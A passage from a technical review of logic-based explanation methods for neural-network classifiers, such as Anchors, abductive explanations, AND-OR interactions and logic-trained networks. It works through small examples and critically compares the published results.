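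These results show that a high saliency score is an unreliable sign that a feature matters logically. The scores may still describe the networks correctly. Even when a network always picks the right class, an irrelevant input can shift its output score a little without changing the class, and a saliency method that reports this shift is correct about the network.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025), a follow-up with 21 datasets and 14 methods, also examined what negative scores mean. It compared ranking these scores below positive ones, counting them as zero, and using only their size. The best choice depended on the method. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best with negative scores counted as zero, while Integrated Gradients did best when only size counted. The paper also tested scores for pairs of features, since a single score per feature loses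 information about how features interact.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced Anchors in 2018. The method explains a prediction with a rule that joins several conditions with AND. The input satisfies all the conditions, and the classifier should give the same answer for most similar inputs that also satisfy them. To check this, the method generates variations z of the input x and estimates the precision of a rule A:

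precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

It accepts a rule whose estimated precision is high enough, for example at least 95%.

For f at (1,1,0), the rule "x1 = 1" has a precision of 75% if the variations set x2 and x3 to 1 independently with a probability of 50% each, so it fails the test. Adding "x2 = 1" raises the precision to 100%. If the probability is 80% instead, "x1 = 1" is wrong only when x2 and x3 are both 0, which happens in 4% of cases. The shorter rule then passes the test, even though the input (1,0,0) is a counterexample.

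An anchor can use ranges, so it may apply to many inputs. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, give an example in which an anchor for a classifier of iris flowers predicts "versicolor" if the sepal width is at most 3.0 and the petal length is above 1.5. They object that such rules can have counterexamples and can contain unnecessary conditions. A few counterexamples may be acceptable in a rough summary, but they are a serious fault if someone relies on the rule to check a diagnosis or a loan decision.

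### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. Let E be a set of feature values from the input, D the range of values that each feature can take, and P the statement that the classifier gives the same answer as it does for this input. E is an abductive explanation if

- E and D together imply P, and
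- no smaller set contained in E does so.

For f at (1,1,0), the only abductive explanation is "x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1". With these two values, the answer is "yes" for either value of x3. Both conditions are necessary, because dropping the one on x1 would allow (0,1,0) and dropping the one on x2 would allow (1,0,0), and the answer for both inputs is "no". For (1,1,1) there are two explanations, "x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1" and "x1 = 1 AND x3 = 1". For (1,0,0), the explanation for the "no" is "x2 = 0 AND x3 = 0", and the value of x1 doesn't matter.

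Joining the explanations of all the "yes" inputs with OR gives (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), a rule for the whole class. This is feasible with three features, but most real classifiers have too many possible inputs.

#### Finding one with a solver

Rocha Filho and colleagues describe a procedure that follows 2019 work by Ignatiev and colleagues. The procedure starts with all the input's values and removes each one in turn. If the remaining values still guarantee the prediction, the removed value stays out. Otherwise, the procedure puts it back.

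For f at (1,1,1), the procedure keeps x1, removes x2 because x1 and x3 are enough, and then keeps x3. If it tried x3 before x2, it would return x1 and x2 instead. The order can also affect the length of the explanation. For g at (1,1,1), "x1 = 1" is enough alone, but a procedure that tries x1 first removes it and returns "x2 = 1 AND x3 = 1". This explanation is minimal, because dropping either condition would make it insufficient, but it isn't the shortest.

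With three features, one can check every case by hand. For a neural network, a solver searches for a counterexample, an input that has the remaining values but gets a different answer. If the solver proves that none exists, the values are sufficient. The solver needs the network in the form of equations and inequalities. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The encoding writes the sum as

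weighted sum = output − s

where neither the output nor s can be negative, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 forces at least one of them to be zero. For a sum of 2, the output is 2 and s is 0. For a sum of −3, the output is 0 and s is 3.

Every ReLU neuron can therefore be in one of two states, and the number of possible combinations of states doubles with each neuron. A network with 34 hidden neurons has up to about 17 billion combinations. A solver can rule out many at once, but the search may still become too slow for large networks. Anchors, like the pedagogical methods for class rules, needs only the classifier's predictions. Finding an abductive explanation is slower and requires access to the weights, but the explanation has no exceptions within the stated ranges.

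#### Combinations that can't occur

The guarantee covers every combination of values within the ranges in D, including combinations that never occur. Suppose that x2 means "owns a home" and x3 means "rents a home", and that everyone in the data does exactly one of these. Then "x1 = 1" guarantees a "yes" for every real person. But the solver still finds (1,0,0), a person who neither owns nor rents, so it keeps the condition on x2 or x3. The explanation is correct but longer than necessary. If someone knows the rule "exactly one of x2 and x3 is true", adding it to D would shorten the explanation.

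Anchors samples variations of the input, so impossible combinations can affect its result. If the variations change x2 and x3 independently, the impossible cases lower the precision of "x1 = 1". If the variations resemble real people, the rule's precision is 100%. Realistic variations help Anchors find the shorter rule without anyone stating the constraint, but the method can't prove that the rule has no exceptions.

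### Explanations that cover more inputs

A condition such as "age = 56" applies to few people, so Rocha Filho and colleagues replace exact values with ranges. The result, called an inflated abductive explanation, guarantees the prediction for all values within the ranges. Izza and colleagues had earlier widened each range in small steps, checking the guarantee after each one. Small steps make this slow, but a larger step can go past the point where the guarantee holds, which leaves the range narrower than it could be.

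The first of the new methods, Onestep, instead uses the solver to find the nearest value at which the prediction could change, and ends the range just before it. This can use up all the available room on one feature. Suppose a classifier predicts "yes" when u + v is at most 10, and the input is u = 4 and v = 4. With v fixed at 4, u can rise to 6. Once the range for u extends to 6, v can't rise above 4.

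The second method, Twostep, first widens each range only part of the way. If it goes halfway, the limit on u rises to 5. With that limit, v could also reach 5, so Twostep raises the limit on v halfway, to 4.5. A second pass uses the remaining room to raise the limit on u to 5.5, and the final explanation allows both features to rise.

Rocha Filho and colleagues tested both methods on 12 datasets with 4 to 34 features. Each network had one hidden layer with as many neurons as its dataset had features. The table gives averages per explanation for five of the datasets, with Twostep's first pass set to go a quarter of the way.

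| Data | Features | Records covered, Onestep | Records covered, Twostep | Seconds, Onestep | Seconds, Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 149.6 | 157.8 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Types of glass | 9 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.70 | 3.02 |
| Radar signals | 34 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.94 | 4.02 |

The largest gain, 73% on the glass data, amounts to about one more record per explanation. On all five datasets with 13 or more features, the explanations for the networks covered almost no records except the ones they came from. A record has to fall within every range to be covered, which becomes unlikely when there are many ranges. If each of ten independent ranges contained 70% of the records, only about 3% would satisfy all ten.

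Explanations that give ranges are also easier to use than ones that give exact values. But when the data has many features, they still describe little more than a single case, so a reader could not use them to predict how the network treats other patients.

### Using the states of hidden neurons

Ranges also treat each feature separately, so they can't express a relation such as "b is at most a + c". *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) allows any formula that guarantees the class. It speeds up the search by using whether each hidden neuron is active or inactive for the input.

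Their small example has three inputs, a, b and c, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden ReLU neurons. The neurons have the weighted sums

h1 = 2a + c

h2 = b − a − c

The network picks class 1 if the output of the first neuron is at least four times that of the second. For the input (1,1,3), h1 is 5 and h2 is −3, so the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. As long as the neurons stay in these states, the second outputs zero and the network picks class 1. The conditions for staying in them are

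2a + c > 0 AND b ≤ a + c

This formula guarantees class 1 and shows how the features relate. An abductive explanation for the same input is "b = 1 AND c = 3". It is also correct, but it doesn't show that b only has to stay at or below a + c.

In a larger network, Kolárik and colleagues can fix all the neurons in their current states and add the corresponding conditions to the explanation, so the solver doesn't have to consider both states of each neuron. They can also leave the neurons free and have the solver try their current states first, which saves time without restricting the explanation. In a hybrid version, they find a similar input from another class and fix only the neurons that are in the same state for both inputs.

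The solver uses Craig interpolation to derive a more general formula from the proof that the input can't belong to another class. This formula still rules out every other class. Interpolation needs only one proof, whereas the procedure for abductive explanations checks each feature separately.

#### Size and speed

Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with 50 neurons in each hidden layer. The image networks had up to 14 layers and the medical networks up to 8, so the largest had about 700 hidden neurons. The images had up to 3,072 input values. The time limit for each explanation was 5 minutes for medical data, 10 minutes for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and 15 minutes for traffic signs.

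On heart-attack data, an earlier method that neither guides the solver nor fixes neurons never finished for networks with more than four layers, while the new versions handled much deeper ones. Fixing all neurons worked best for the medical data and traffic signs but ran out of time on some deeper networks for digits and photographs, where the hybrid version did better. VeriX, an earlier tool that frees one feature at a time, was slightly faster than all the new versions on the heart-attack data, which has only 13 features, but much slower on images because they have so many. With 200 neurons per layer, more of the methods ran out of time.

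On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation from the version that fixed all neurons contained the corresponding explanation from the version that only guided the solver, although fixing neurons might be expected to make explanations narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region left after fixing the neurons is still large and that its simpler shape makes it easier to generalise.

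The new method's explanations can be too large to read. They can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, while an explanation from VeriX takes up a few kilobytes. Kolárik and colleagues therefore compute pictures from the formulas, showing, for example, how far each pixel of a digit can darken without changing the prediction. The method solves only part of the problem for a reader who wants a short formula, as in the example with a, b and c.

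### AND-OR interactions

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) divides a network's output score into contributions from sets of features. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" suggest calm only when all three are present, so they have an AND effect. In a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either word is enough to make the review negative, so the pair has an OR effect.

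To calculate these effects, the method hides some features by replacing them with fixed values, called the baseline. Let N be the set of all features, and let v(T) be the network's output when only the features in T keep their actual values. |S| is the number of features in S. The AND effect of S is

AND(S) = sum over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L)

For two features, this is v({x1,x2}) − v({x1}) − v({x2}) + v(∅). It measures what the two features add together beyond what each adds alone. The OR effect uses the outputs that remain when features are hidden:

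OR(S) = −(sum over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(N without L))

This formula applies to every set except the empty one, whose effect is v(∅). An AND effect counts towards the output when all the features in its set are present, and an OR effect counts when at least one is.

For f at (1,1,1) with a baseline of zero, the output v is 1 for {x1,x2}, {x1,x3} and {x1,x2,x3}, and 0 for every other set. The table lists every nonzero effect for an explanation that uses only AND effects and for one that uses only OR effects.

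| Set | AND effects only | OR effects only |
|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 0 | +1 |
| {x1,x2} | +1 | 0 |
| {x1,x3} | +1 | 0 |
| {x2,x3} | 0 | +1 |
| {x1,x2,x3} | −1 | −1 |

In the AND account, {x1,x2} and {x1,x3} are each enough for a "yes". When all three features are present, both pairs contribute, which would make the total 2. The effect of −1 corrects this double counting.

The AND effects distinguish f from g, even though their Shapley values are the same. The AND effects of g are +1 for {x1}, +1 for {x2,x3} and −1 for all three features. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares of the AND effects, where each effect is divided equally among the features in its set. This sum loses the information about which features act together. For x1, it is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 in f and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 in g.

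#### When OR effects shorten the account

One OR effect can replace many AND effects. The formula "x2 OR x3" on its own needs three AND effects (+1 for x2, +1 for x3 and −1 for the pair) but only one OR effect. An OR of ten features needs 1,023 AND effects but still only one OR effect. In f, the AND with x1 prevents this reduction, and any exact combination of AND and OR effects has at least three terms.

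Li and Zhang therefore split the output into two parts, explain one with AND effects and the other with OR effects, and choose the split that minimises the sum of the effects' sizes. To remove minor effects, they can also allow a small error, which they suggest limiting to 5% of the difference between the output for the full input and the output with every feature hidden.

This criterion doesn't always yield a single account. For f, the AND effects and the OR effects in the table each have sizes that add up to 3, and no mixture of the two has a smaller total. Both accounts match f's outputs exactly, but the AND account presents f as two overlapping pairs, while the OR account presents it as x1 combined with "x2 or x3".

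#### What exactness and the baseline mean

Li and Zhang call an explanation faithful if the effects add up to the network's output for every possible choice of hidden features. Without the allowance for small errors, their effects always meet this condition. But so would effects calculated from a table of random numbers, because the formulas can divide any set of outputs this way. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the network has learned concepts such as "take it easy". Better evidence would be a few large effects that account for nearly all of the output, since random numbers would usually produce many effects of similar size.

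The effects also depend on the baseline. Suppose that hiding x1 leaves it at 1, while hiding x2 or x3 still sets them to 0. For the same classifier and input, (1,1,1), the AND effects are now +1 for x2, +1 for x3 and −1 for the pair, and a single OR effect for {x2,x3} replaces all three. The explanation no longer includes x1, although f outputs "yes" only when x1 is 1. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret the effects, because it determines which facts the explanation assumes.

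Calculating all the effects exactly requires the network's output for every combination of hidden features, or about a million outputs for 20 features. Many of these altered inputs may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Schwenke and Atzmueller note that a neural network can't fully ignore an input and that the influence of a hidden one is often unclear. For example, the network still responds to a grey patch over part of a photograph, so an effect may partly reflect the patch instead of the absence of what it covers.

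## Networks trained to yield logical formulas

Nearly all the methods so far take a trained network as it is. Other networks are designed to learn logic during training, which makes their formulas easier to read. For some of these networks, the formula produced after training is still an approximation, while for others it gives the same output as the network for every input.

### Logic Explained Networks

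*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of classifiers whose inputs are concept scores, numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly each named concept is present. For patient data, the concepts can come straight from the records. Blood pressure, for example, becomes five yes-or-no concepts from "very low" to "very high". For photographs, a separate network trained on labelled images must first predict the concepts. The formula then explains only the step from concepts to class, not how the first network recognised a concept such as a hooked bill from pixels.

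A truth table for 90 concepts would have 2⁹⁰ rows, so training has to push the network to use few of them. Ciravegna and colleagues offer three ready-made versions, which apply this pressure in different places:

- The ψ network limits every neuron to a few inputs, usually between two and nine. Each neuron gets its own rule, and substituting the rules into one another gives a formula for the class. The strict limit makes the network a poor classifier.
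- The μ network removes weak concepts at the input and leaves the hidden layers free. It classifies better, but only the network as a whole has a logical reading.
- The ReLU network keeps all its connections and selects the important concepts separately for each input. It classifies best, but an explanation that suits one input may not suit the rest of the class.

These networks normally solve the task themselves, although one can also train them to imitate another classifier.

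### Relevance scores and the entropy penalty

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, apply the pressure in the first layer, separately for each class. Every concept j has one weight to each neuron in that layer. The sum of the sizes of these weights is a first measure of the concept's relevance:

γⱼ = |w₁ⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ| + …

A softmax function turns these sums into shares that add up to 1, so the concepts compete with each other:

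αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / (sum over all concepts l of exp(γₗ/τ))

The user chooses τ, called the temperature. A low τ gives nearly everything to the strongest concept, and a high τ makes the shares almost equal. Dividing each share by the largest one gives the relevance score:

rⱼ = αⱼ / (largest α)

The layer multiplies each concept's score by rⱼ before it applies its weights. A concept with a relevance near 0 therefore has almost no effect on the rest of the network.

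Training minimises the usual classification error plus a penalty:

loss = classification error + λ × (sum over classes of H), where H = −(sum over concepts of αⱼ log αⱼ)

H is the entropy of the shares. It is 0 when one concept has the whole share and highest when all concepts have equal shares. A larger λ makes the network rely on fewer concepts, which may lower its accuracy.

Barbiero and colleagues compared the entropy penalty with a simpler penalty on the size of the weights, using a small artificial dataset in which one class depends only on x1 and x2. The entropy penalty reduced the relevance of irrelevant inputs to nearly zero, but with the weight penalty, x3 still had a relevance of about 0.99 for that class.

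After training, a concept stays in the formula if its relevance is at least 0.5. Because the softmax denominators cancel, this requires its γ to be within about 0.69 × τ of the largest γ. Suppose three concepts have γ values of 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0. With τ = 0.7, their relevance scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.06, so the formula uses only the first two. With τ = 5, the scores are 1, 0.96 and 0.67, so it uses all three.

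The cut-off is one reason the formula is an approximation. It removes a concept with a relevance of 0.4 from the formula, but 40% of that concept's score still enters the network and can decide a close case.

### From a truth table to a formula

The method now runs a set of inputs through the network. It rounds the score of each remaining concept, and the network's output, to true or false at a threshold of 0.5. Each input becomes a row in a truth table, and each row whose output is true becomes a conjunction (an AND) of all the remaining concepts, with NOT before the false ones.

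Ciravegna and colleagues use a network that should answer "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is true. An input with scores of 0.2 and 0.7 counts as "A false, B true" and gives the conjunction "NOT A AND B". Scores of 0.6 and 0.3 give "A AND NOT B". To see how the method selects conjunctions, suppose that there are 200 inputs:

| A | B | Inputs | Network answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
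| false | false | 50 | 0 |
| false | true | 60 | 60 |
| true | false | 50 | 50 |
| true | true | 40 | 1 |

The single "yes" in the last row comes from an input that scores 0.55 for A and 0.95 for B. Rounding makes A true, but the network uses the unrounded scores and treats A as nearly absent. This input adds a third conjunction, "A AND B".

The method ranks the conjunctions by support, the number of inputs for which each is true. Here the order is "NOT A AND B" (60), "A AND NOT B" (50) and "A AND B" (40). It joins them with OR one at a time, for as long as the formula's accuracy on validation data improves. If the validation data has the same proportions, the first conjunction alone is right on 75% of inputs and the first two together on 100%. Adding the third would lower this to 80%, so the method leaves it out. The result is

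(NOT A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B)

This formula agrees with the network on 199 of the 200 inputs. The network misclassifies the other input, and the formula doesn't reproduce this mistake because the method selects conjunctions by their accuracy against the correct classes.

The standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm can then shorten the formula without changing its meaning. Another mismatch arises because combinations that never occur in the data contribute no conjunction, so the formula may be false for them even where the network would output "yes".

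### Four case studies from 2021

Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy-based network on four tasks:

- predicting whether intensive-care patients recover or die, from 90 concepts;
- separating electoral democracies from other states, from 82 indices covering 202 countries since 1789;
- deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, after another network has recognised the digit;
- identifying 200 bird species from 108 visual attributes, which another network predicts from photographs.

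They compared it with decision trees and Bayesian Rule Lists (BRL), a program that collects frequent combinations of conditions and uses Bayesian statistics to pick the best list of rules. The table gives averages over five runs. The rules' F1-score measures how well the rules themselves identify the correct classes. The times include training.

| | Patients | Democracies | Digits | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
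| Accuracy, entropy-based network | 79.1% | 94.5% | 99.8% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy, decision tree | 77.5% | 85.6% | 99.8% | 81.6% |
| F1-score of rules, network | 66.9% | 89.9% | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| F1-score of rules, tree | 69.2% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 89.4% |
| F1-score of rules, BRL | 70.6% | 91.2% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Conditions, network | 3.5 | 3.1 | 50 | 3.7 |
| Conditions, tree | 66.6 | 30.2 | 47.5 | 45.9 |
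| Conditions, BRL | 57.7 | 145.7 | 1,352 | 8.9 |
| Fidelity of the network's formulas | 79.1% | 90.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Seconds, network | 23 | 60 | 138 | 172 |
| Seconds, tree | 0.06 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Seconds, BRL | 440 | 22,843 | 2,595 | 264,678 |

The constraints reduced the network's accuracy only slightly. An ordinary network reached 94.5% on the democracies and 93.1% on the birds. But the formulas, which are what a reader uses, were less accurate than BRL's rules on all four tasks. Their advantage is that they are short, with fewer than four conditions on average on three of the tasks.

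The comparison favours the network in two ways. Barbiero and colleagues limited the height of the trees to keep their rules short, so 81.6% isn't the best a decision tree could do on the birds. They also tuned the network's settings but left BRL at its defaults, because tuning it would have taken too long. BRL needed about three days for the birds. They describe their method as only slightly slower than decision trees, but it took between 21 and almost 400 times as long. This hardly matters in practice, since every run of the network finished within about three minutes.

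Trees and BRL classify patients using the rules themselves, so fidelity is not an issue for them. The network's formulas, however, disagree with the network for about one patient in five. In one run, the formula for recovery was "NOT liver disease AND NOT stroke AND NOT cancer", and the formula for death was "cancer OR (high age AND NOT normal iv_day_1)", where iv_day_1 is a measurement from the first day. A young patient with a stroke and no cancer satisfies neither formula, while an old patient with an abnormal iv_day_1 and none of the three diseases satisfies both. The network always predicts exactly one outcome, so in each case at least one formula must misstate its prediction.

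The digit formulas are long because all ten digits passed the cut-off. The formula for "even" has five conjunctions of ten conditions each, such as "zero AND NOT one AND NOT two ... AND NOT nine". Since every image shows exactly one digit, it could be shortened to "zero OR two OR four OR six OR eight".

For the birds, one formula identifies the black-billed cuckoo by "grey legs AND brown crown". Like ERIC's rules, it only has to separate the network's own classes. The concept labels also made the task easier because they were the same for every image of a species. Barbiero and colleagues marked an attribute as present in all images of a species if it appeared in at least half of them, and as absent from all of them otherwise.

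The concepts in the formulas also changed from run to run. The network's score for how often the same concepts recurred was 100% for the digits but only 29% for the patients and 36% for the birds. A formula from one run may therefore depend as much on the sample or starting weights as on anything stable about the task.

These results date from 2021. Newer designs have since addressed the gap between formula and network, and have been compared with more recent rule learners than BRL. However, the two papers discussed below that report broad comparisons with other rule learners (on TT-Sparse and Logic of Hypotheses) don't include the entropy-based network, so they don't show whether it or the newer designs would do better on the same data.

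### Nodes that are small truth tables

*TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) keeps its truth tables complete by limiting their size. Each node has only k true-or-false inputs, with k small enough for a program to check all 2ᵏ combinations. The node outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is above zero.

Suppose a node has three inputs, a, b and c, and outputs 1 when 2a + b − c − 1 is above zero. This is the case for three of the eight combinations: a alone, a with b, and all three together. The node's exact formula is

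(a AND b) OR (a AND NOT c)

The difficult part is learning which k inputs each node should have. A node gives every available feature a score and uses the k features with the highest scores. But a small change in a score usually leaves this selection the same, so ordinary training would get no signal about which features to try instead. When updating the weights, Soegeng and colleagues therefore replace the all-or-nothing selection with a smooth one:

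πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c)

Here sᵢ is the feature's score, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c is the constant that makes the πᵢ sum to k. A feature just outside the top k still has a πᵢ above zero, so training can raise its score until the node selects it.

Enforcing the limit from the start worked better than cutting connections later. On heart-disease data, TT-Sparse reached an AUC of 0.931 with 11 conditions. A network trained with all its connections and pruned afterwards reached 0.902 with 155 conditions.

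#### How exact the rules are

Soegeng and colleagues shorten the formulas by letting the Quine–McCluskey algorithm assign either output to combinations that never occur in the training data. If a and c never occur together without b, the formula above shrinks to "a". For nodes with six inputs, this reduces the average length from 19.2 conditions to 7.1. But if a new input has a and c without b, the node outputs 0 while the rule "a" is true. Shortening therefore makes the rules, which were exact for all combinations, exact only for those in the training data.

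The model also bases its prediction on a sum of weights rather than a single formula. Its last layer adds up the weights of the rules that are true, plus weights for individual features, and converts the total into a class or a number, so a reader gets something like a scorecard of logical rules.

#### Results on 28 datasets

Soegeng and colleagues tested TT-Sparse on 28 tabular datasets. Among the interpretable models, it had the highest AUC on all seven tasks with more than two classes and the best average rank on the 14 with two classes (1.53, against 3.07 for the runner-up, RuleFit). RuleFit was slightly better on the seven regression tasks. TT-Sparse roughly matched TabM, a strong neural network for tabular data, on heart disease (0.931 against 0.924) but was far behind it on forest cover type (0.855 against 0.980).

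The rules are often long. Soegeng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can no longer understand rule sets with more than 50 conditions. By their own figures, TT-Sparse exceeded that limit on 20 of the 28 datasets. Shorter versions are possible but usually somewhat less accurate.

A single node also can't represent every formula. For example, it can't represent "exactly one of a and b", because no weighted sum separates the two combinations that satisfy this formula from the two that don't, so the model has to combine several nodes. Soegeng and two colleagues report that this limitation made no practical difference on their data. All three work with Implicant, which sells products based on TT-Sparse, so an independent comparison would be useful.

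### Weights that can be read as connectives

Leandro's Łukasiewicz networks aim to make each neuron a connective, so that no truth table is necessary. They use a logic in which truth has degrees from 0 to 1:

- x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x OR y = min(1, x + y)
- NOT x = 1 − x

These give the usual results when the values are exactly 0 or 1, but the results can be surprising for values in between. For example, the AND of two half-true statements is 0.

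A neuron that adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 can compute exactly these functions. With two weights of 1, it computes AND if the constant is −1 and OR if the constant is 0. More generally, if p weights are 1, n are −1 and the rest are 0, a constant of 1 − p gives the AND of the inputs with nonzero weights and a constant of n gives their OR, with each input whose weight is −1 negated.

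Whole-number weights don't guarantee an exact readout, however. For true-or-false inputs, a neuron with three weights of 1 and a constant of −1 computes the M-of-N rule "2 of {x, y, z}", which is neither an AND nor an OR of its inputs. Leandro's procedure splits such a neuron into pairs and keeps the closest match. The candidates here are "x AND (y OR z)" and "x OR (y AND z)", or the same with the letters exchanged. Each is wrong for one of the eight input combinations, so the readout is again an approximation.

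Leandro compared three training methods on six small datasets, with ten runs each. One computes with rounded weights while adjusting an unrounded copy. Another adds penalties that pull the weights towards −1, 0 and 1. These two methods always produced whole-number weights, but their neurons generally required the approximate procedure.

The third uses a fast optimisation method and adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Where a shortcut rejoins the main path, both weights are fixed at 1, so the neuron there computes AND if its constant is −1 and OR if it is 0. On heart-disease data, the shortcuts raised the number of runs with whole-number weights from none to nine. On breast-cancer data, no run succeeded, even with shortcuts.

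Only one formula in all these experiments was exact without any replacement. It came from MONK-3, an artificial benchmark:

NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)

The formula was right on 97.2% of test cases, but average accuracy over the ten runs was 71.4%. The printed formula also omits the specific shape and colour, although the network's inputs were individual shapes and colours.

Leandro also presents a readable formula for heart disease, with five features and a reported accuracy of 85.0%. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, in which the same training method scores 60.0% on that dataset with no variation between runs. Leandro attributes the constant scores to networks that gave every patient the same answer. The exact correspondence between neurons and connectives is mathematically sound, but these results don't yet show that training can reliably find accurate networks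 that have it.

### Learning logic together with perception

Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, start from a formula with open choices and let training settle them. Square brackets mark a choice. For example,

[a, b] AND [c, d] AND NOT e

stands for four possible formulas, such as "a AND d AND NOT e". If an expert is sure of part of a rule, that part can be fixed and only the rest left open. With enough choices, the network can also learn a formula from nothing.

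To make the choices trainable, the method gives each option a weight between 0 and 1 and replaces [a, b] with

(w₁ AND a) OR (w₂ AND b)

It adjusts the weights so that exactly one is above 0.5, and the option with that weight is the current choice. Random noise during training helps the search move away from poor formulas.

The readout is exact because the method computes the connectives in Gödel logic, where AND is the smaller of two values, OR is the larger, and NOT x is 1 − x. Rounding all the inputs and weights first gives the same answer as rounding only the final output, except when a value is exactly 0.5, which practically never occurs. Other logics lack this property. If AND multiplies its inputs, two values of 0.6 give 0.36, which rounds to false, although both inputs round to true. In Gödel logic, they give 0.6, which rounds to true. The extracted formula therefore has the same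 accuracy as the trained network, including on inputs that never occurred in training.

Bizzaro and Daniele measured how much performance this preserves when rules are extracted, using 12 tabular datasets. MLLP, a competing method that uses multiplication, had an average F1-score of 0.87, but the rules extracted from it averaged 0.84. Logic of Hypotheses scored 0.85 before and after extraction, compared with 0.82 for decision trees and 0.89 for ordinary neural networks. It fell furthest behind the best competing method on the two datasets with the most classes. On letter recognition, which has 26 classes, it scored 0.77 and the neural network scored 0.93. All the methods tested scored about 1.00 on the mushroom dataset, whereas Łukasiewicz networks averaged around 67% accuracy on a version of that dataset.

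#### Noughts and crosses from images

Logic Explained Networks can learn from photographs only if the concepts are labelled. Bizzaro and Daniele tested whether a network can learn the concepts and the formula together when only the final answer is labelled. Each input was a finished game of noughts and crosses, shown as nine images of handwritten digits (0 for a cross, 1 for a nought, 2 for an empty square) and labelled only by whether crosses had won. An image network trained from scratch turned each square into three values, and a logical layer combined the values from all nine squares.

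The correct formula is an OR of eight ANDs, one for each winning line. The version that learned formulas in DNF found exactly this formula in 4 of 30 runs. It also scored highest of all the methods tested, so most of its other runs came close. The rules extracted from MLLP were less accurate, and those from a differentiable logic network failed once the network's values were rounded.

In this experiment, only the logical layer can be read exactly as a formula. Its inputs are three unnamed values per square, and Bizzaro and Daniele had to check which digits activated each value before naming it "cross", "nought" or "empty". This is easy with only three kinds of image, but with street photographs it would raise the same problems as naming any other neuron.

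## Post-hoc and trained-in logic compared

Logic Explained Networks allow an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches because they can either classify inputs themselves or imitate an existing classifier. Ciravegna and colleagues tried both on intensive-care patient records. The network's formula describes the model that makes the prediction when the network classifies patients itself, but is a post-hoc explanation when the network imitates another classifier.

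### One kind of network in two roles

Ciravegna and colleagues trained networks to predict from 90 concepts whether a patient would recover or die within 28 days. They trained a network as the classifier by penalising differences between its predictions and the patients' actual outcomes. They trained it as an imitator by penalising differences between its predictions and those of an existing classifier, which they call the black box. The imitator learned only from the black box's predictions, without access to its weights, so this is a pedagogical method, like Craven and Shavlik's decision tree.

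The table gives averages over ten splits of the data for the three ready-made designs.

| Design | Role | Accuracy | Accuracy of formulas | Fidelity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ network | Classifier | 77.2% | 49.5% | 51.6% | 20.6 |
| ψ network | Imitator | 76.7% | 51.7% | 55.7% | 24.3 |
| μ network | Classifier | 80.0% | 71.8% | 88.4% | 15.8 |
| μ network | Imitator | 79.4% | 71.8% | 88.4% | 15.8 |
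| ReLU network | Classifier | 80.1% | 70.3% | 75.6% | 39.5 |
| ReLU network | Imitator | 80.0% | 70.5% | 74.1% | 61.3 |

The two roles look about equally successful, but the results for imitation are hard to interpret. Ciravegna and colleagues define an imitator's accuracy as its agreement with the black box. By that definition, the μ network disagreed with the classifier it was meant to explain on about one patient in five. They also define an imitator's fidelity as the agreement between its formula and the black box. These definitions can't both be right, because a decision tree predicts with its own rules and so should have equal accuracy and fidelity, yet the tree they trained for comparison has an accuracy of 77.5% and a fidelity of 100%.

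The fidelity column more likely compares each formula with the imitator it came from. In that case, the μ network's formula agreed with the imitator on 88.4% of patients, and the imitator agreed with the black box on 79.4%. Because there are only two possible answers, the formula could agree with the black box on anywhere from 68% to 91% of patients, depending on how much the two sets of disagreements overlap.

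The μ network's formulas have the same accuracy, fidelity and length in both roles, to two decimal places, with the same spread between runs. Networks trained on different targets are unlikely to match this closely by chance, and Ciravegna and colleagues don't explain the match. They also don't report the black box's accuracy.

#### What the formulas reveal about the black box

The published formulas differ more than the averages. As a classifier, the μ network gave this formula for death:

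stroke AND high age AND NOT atrial fibrillation

As an imitator, it gave this one:

atrial fibrillation AND stroke AND NOT high severity score AND NOT normal weight

No patient can satisfy both formulas, because one excludes atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and the other requires it. The black box may have treated this condition differently from what the outcomes justify. But the ψ network, imitating the same black box, produced "stroke AND high age", and the ReLU network's formula didn't mention atrial fibrillation either. The formulas from the three imitating networks have only stroke in common. These are also selected examples, so the difference may come from the choice of run.

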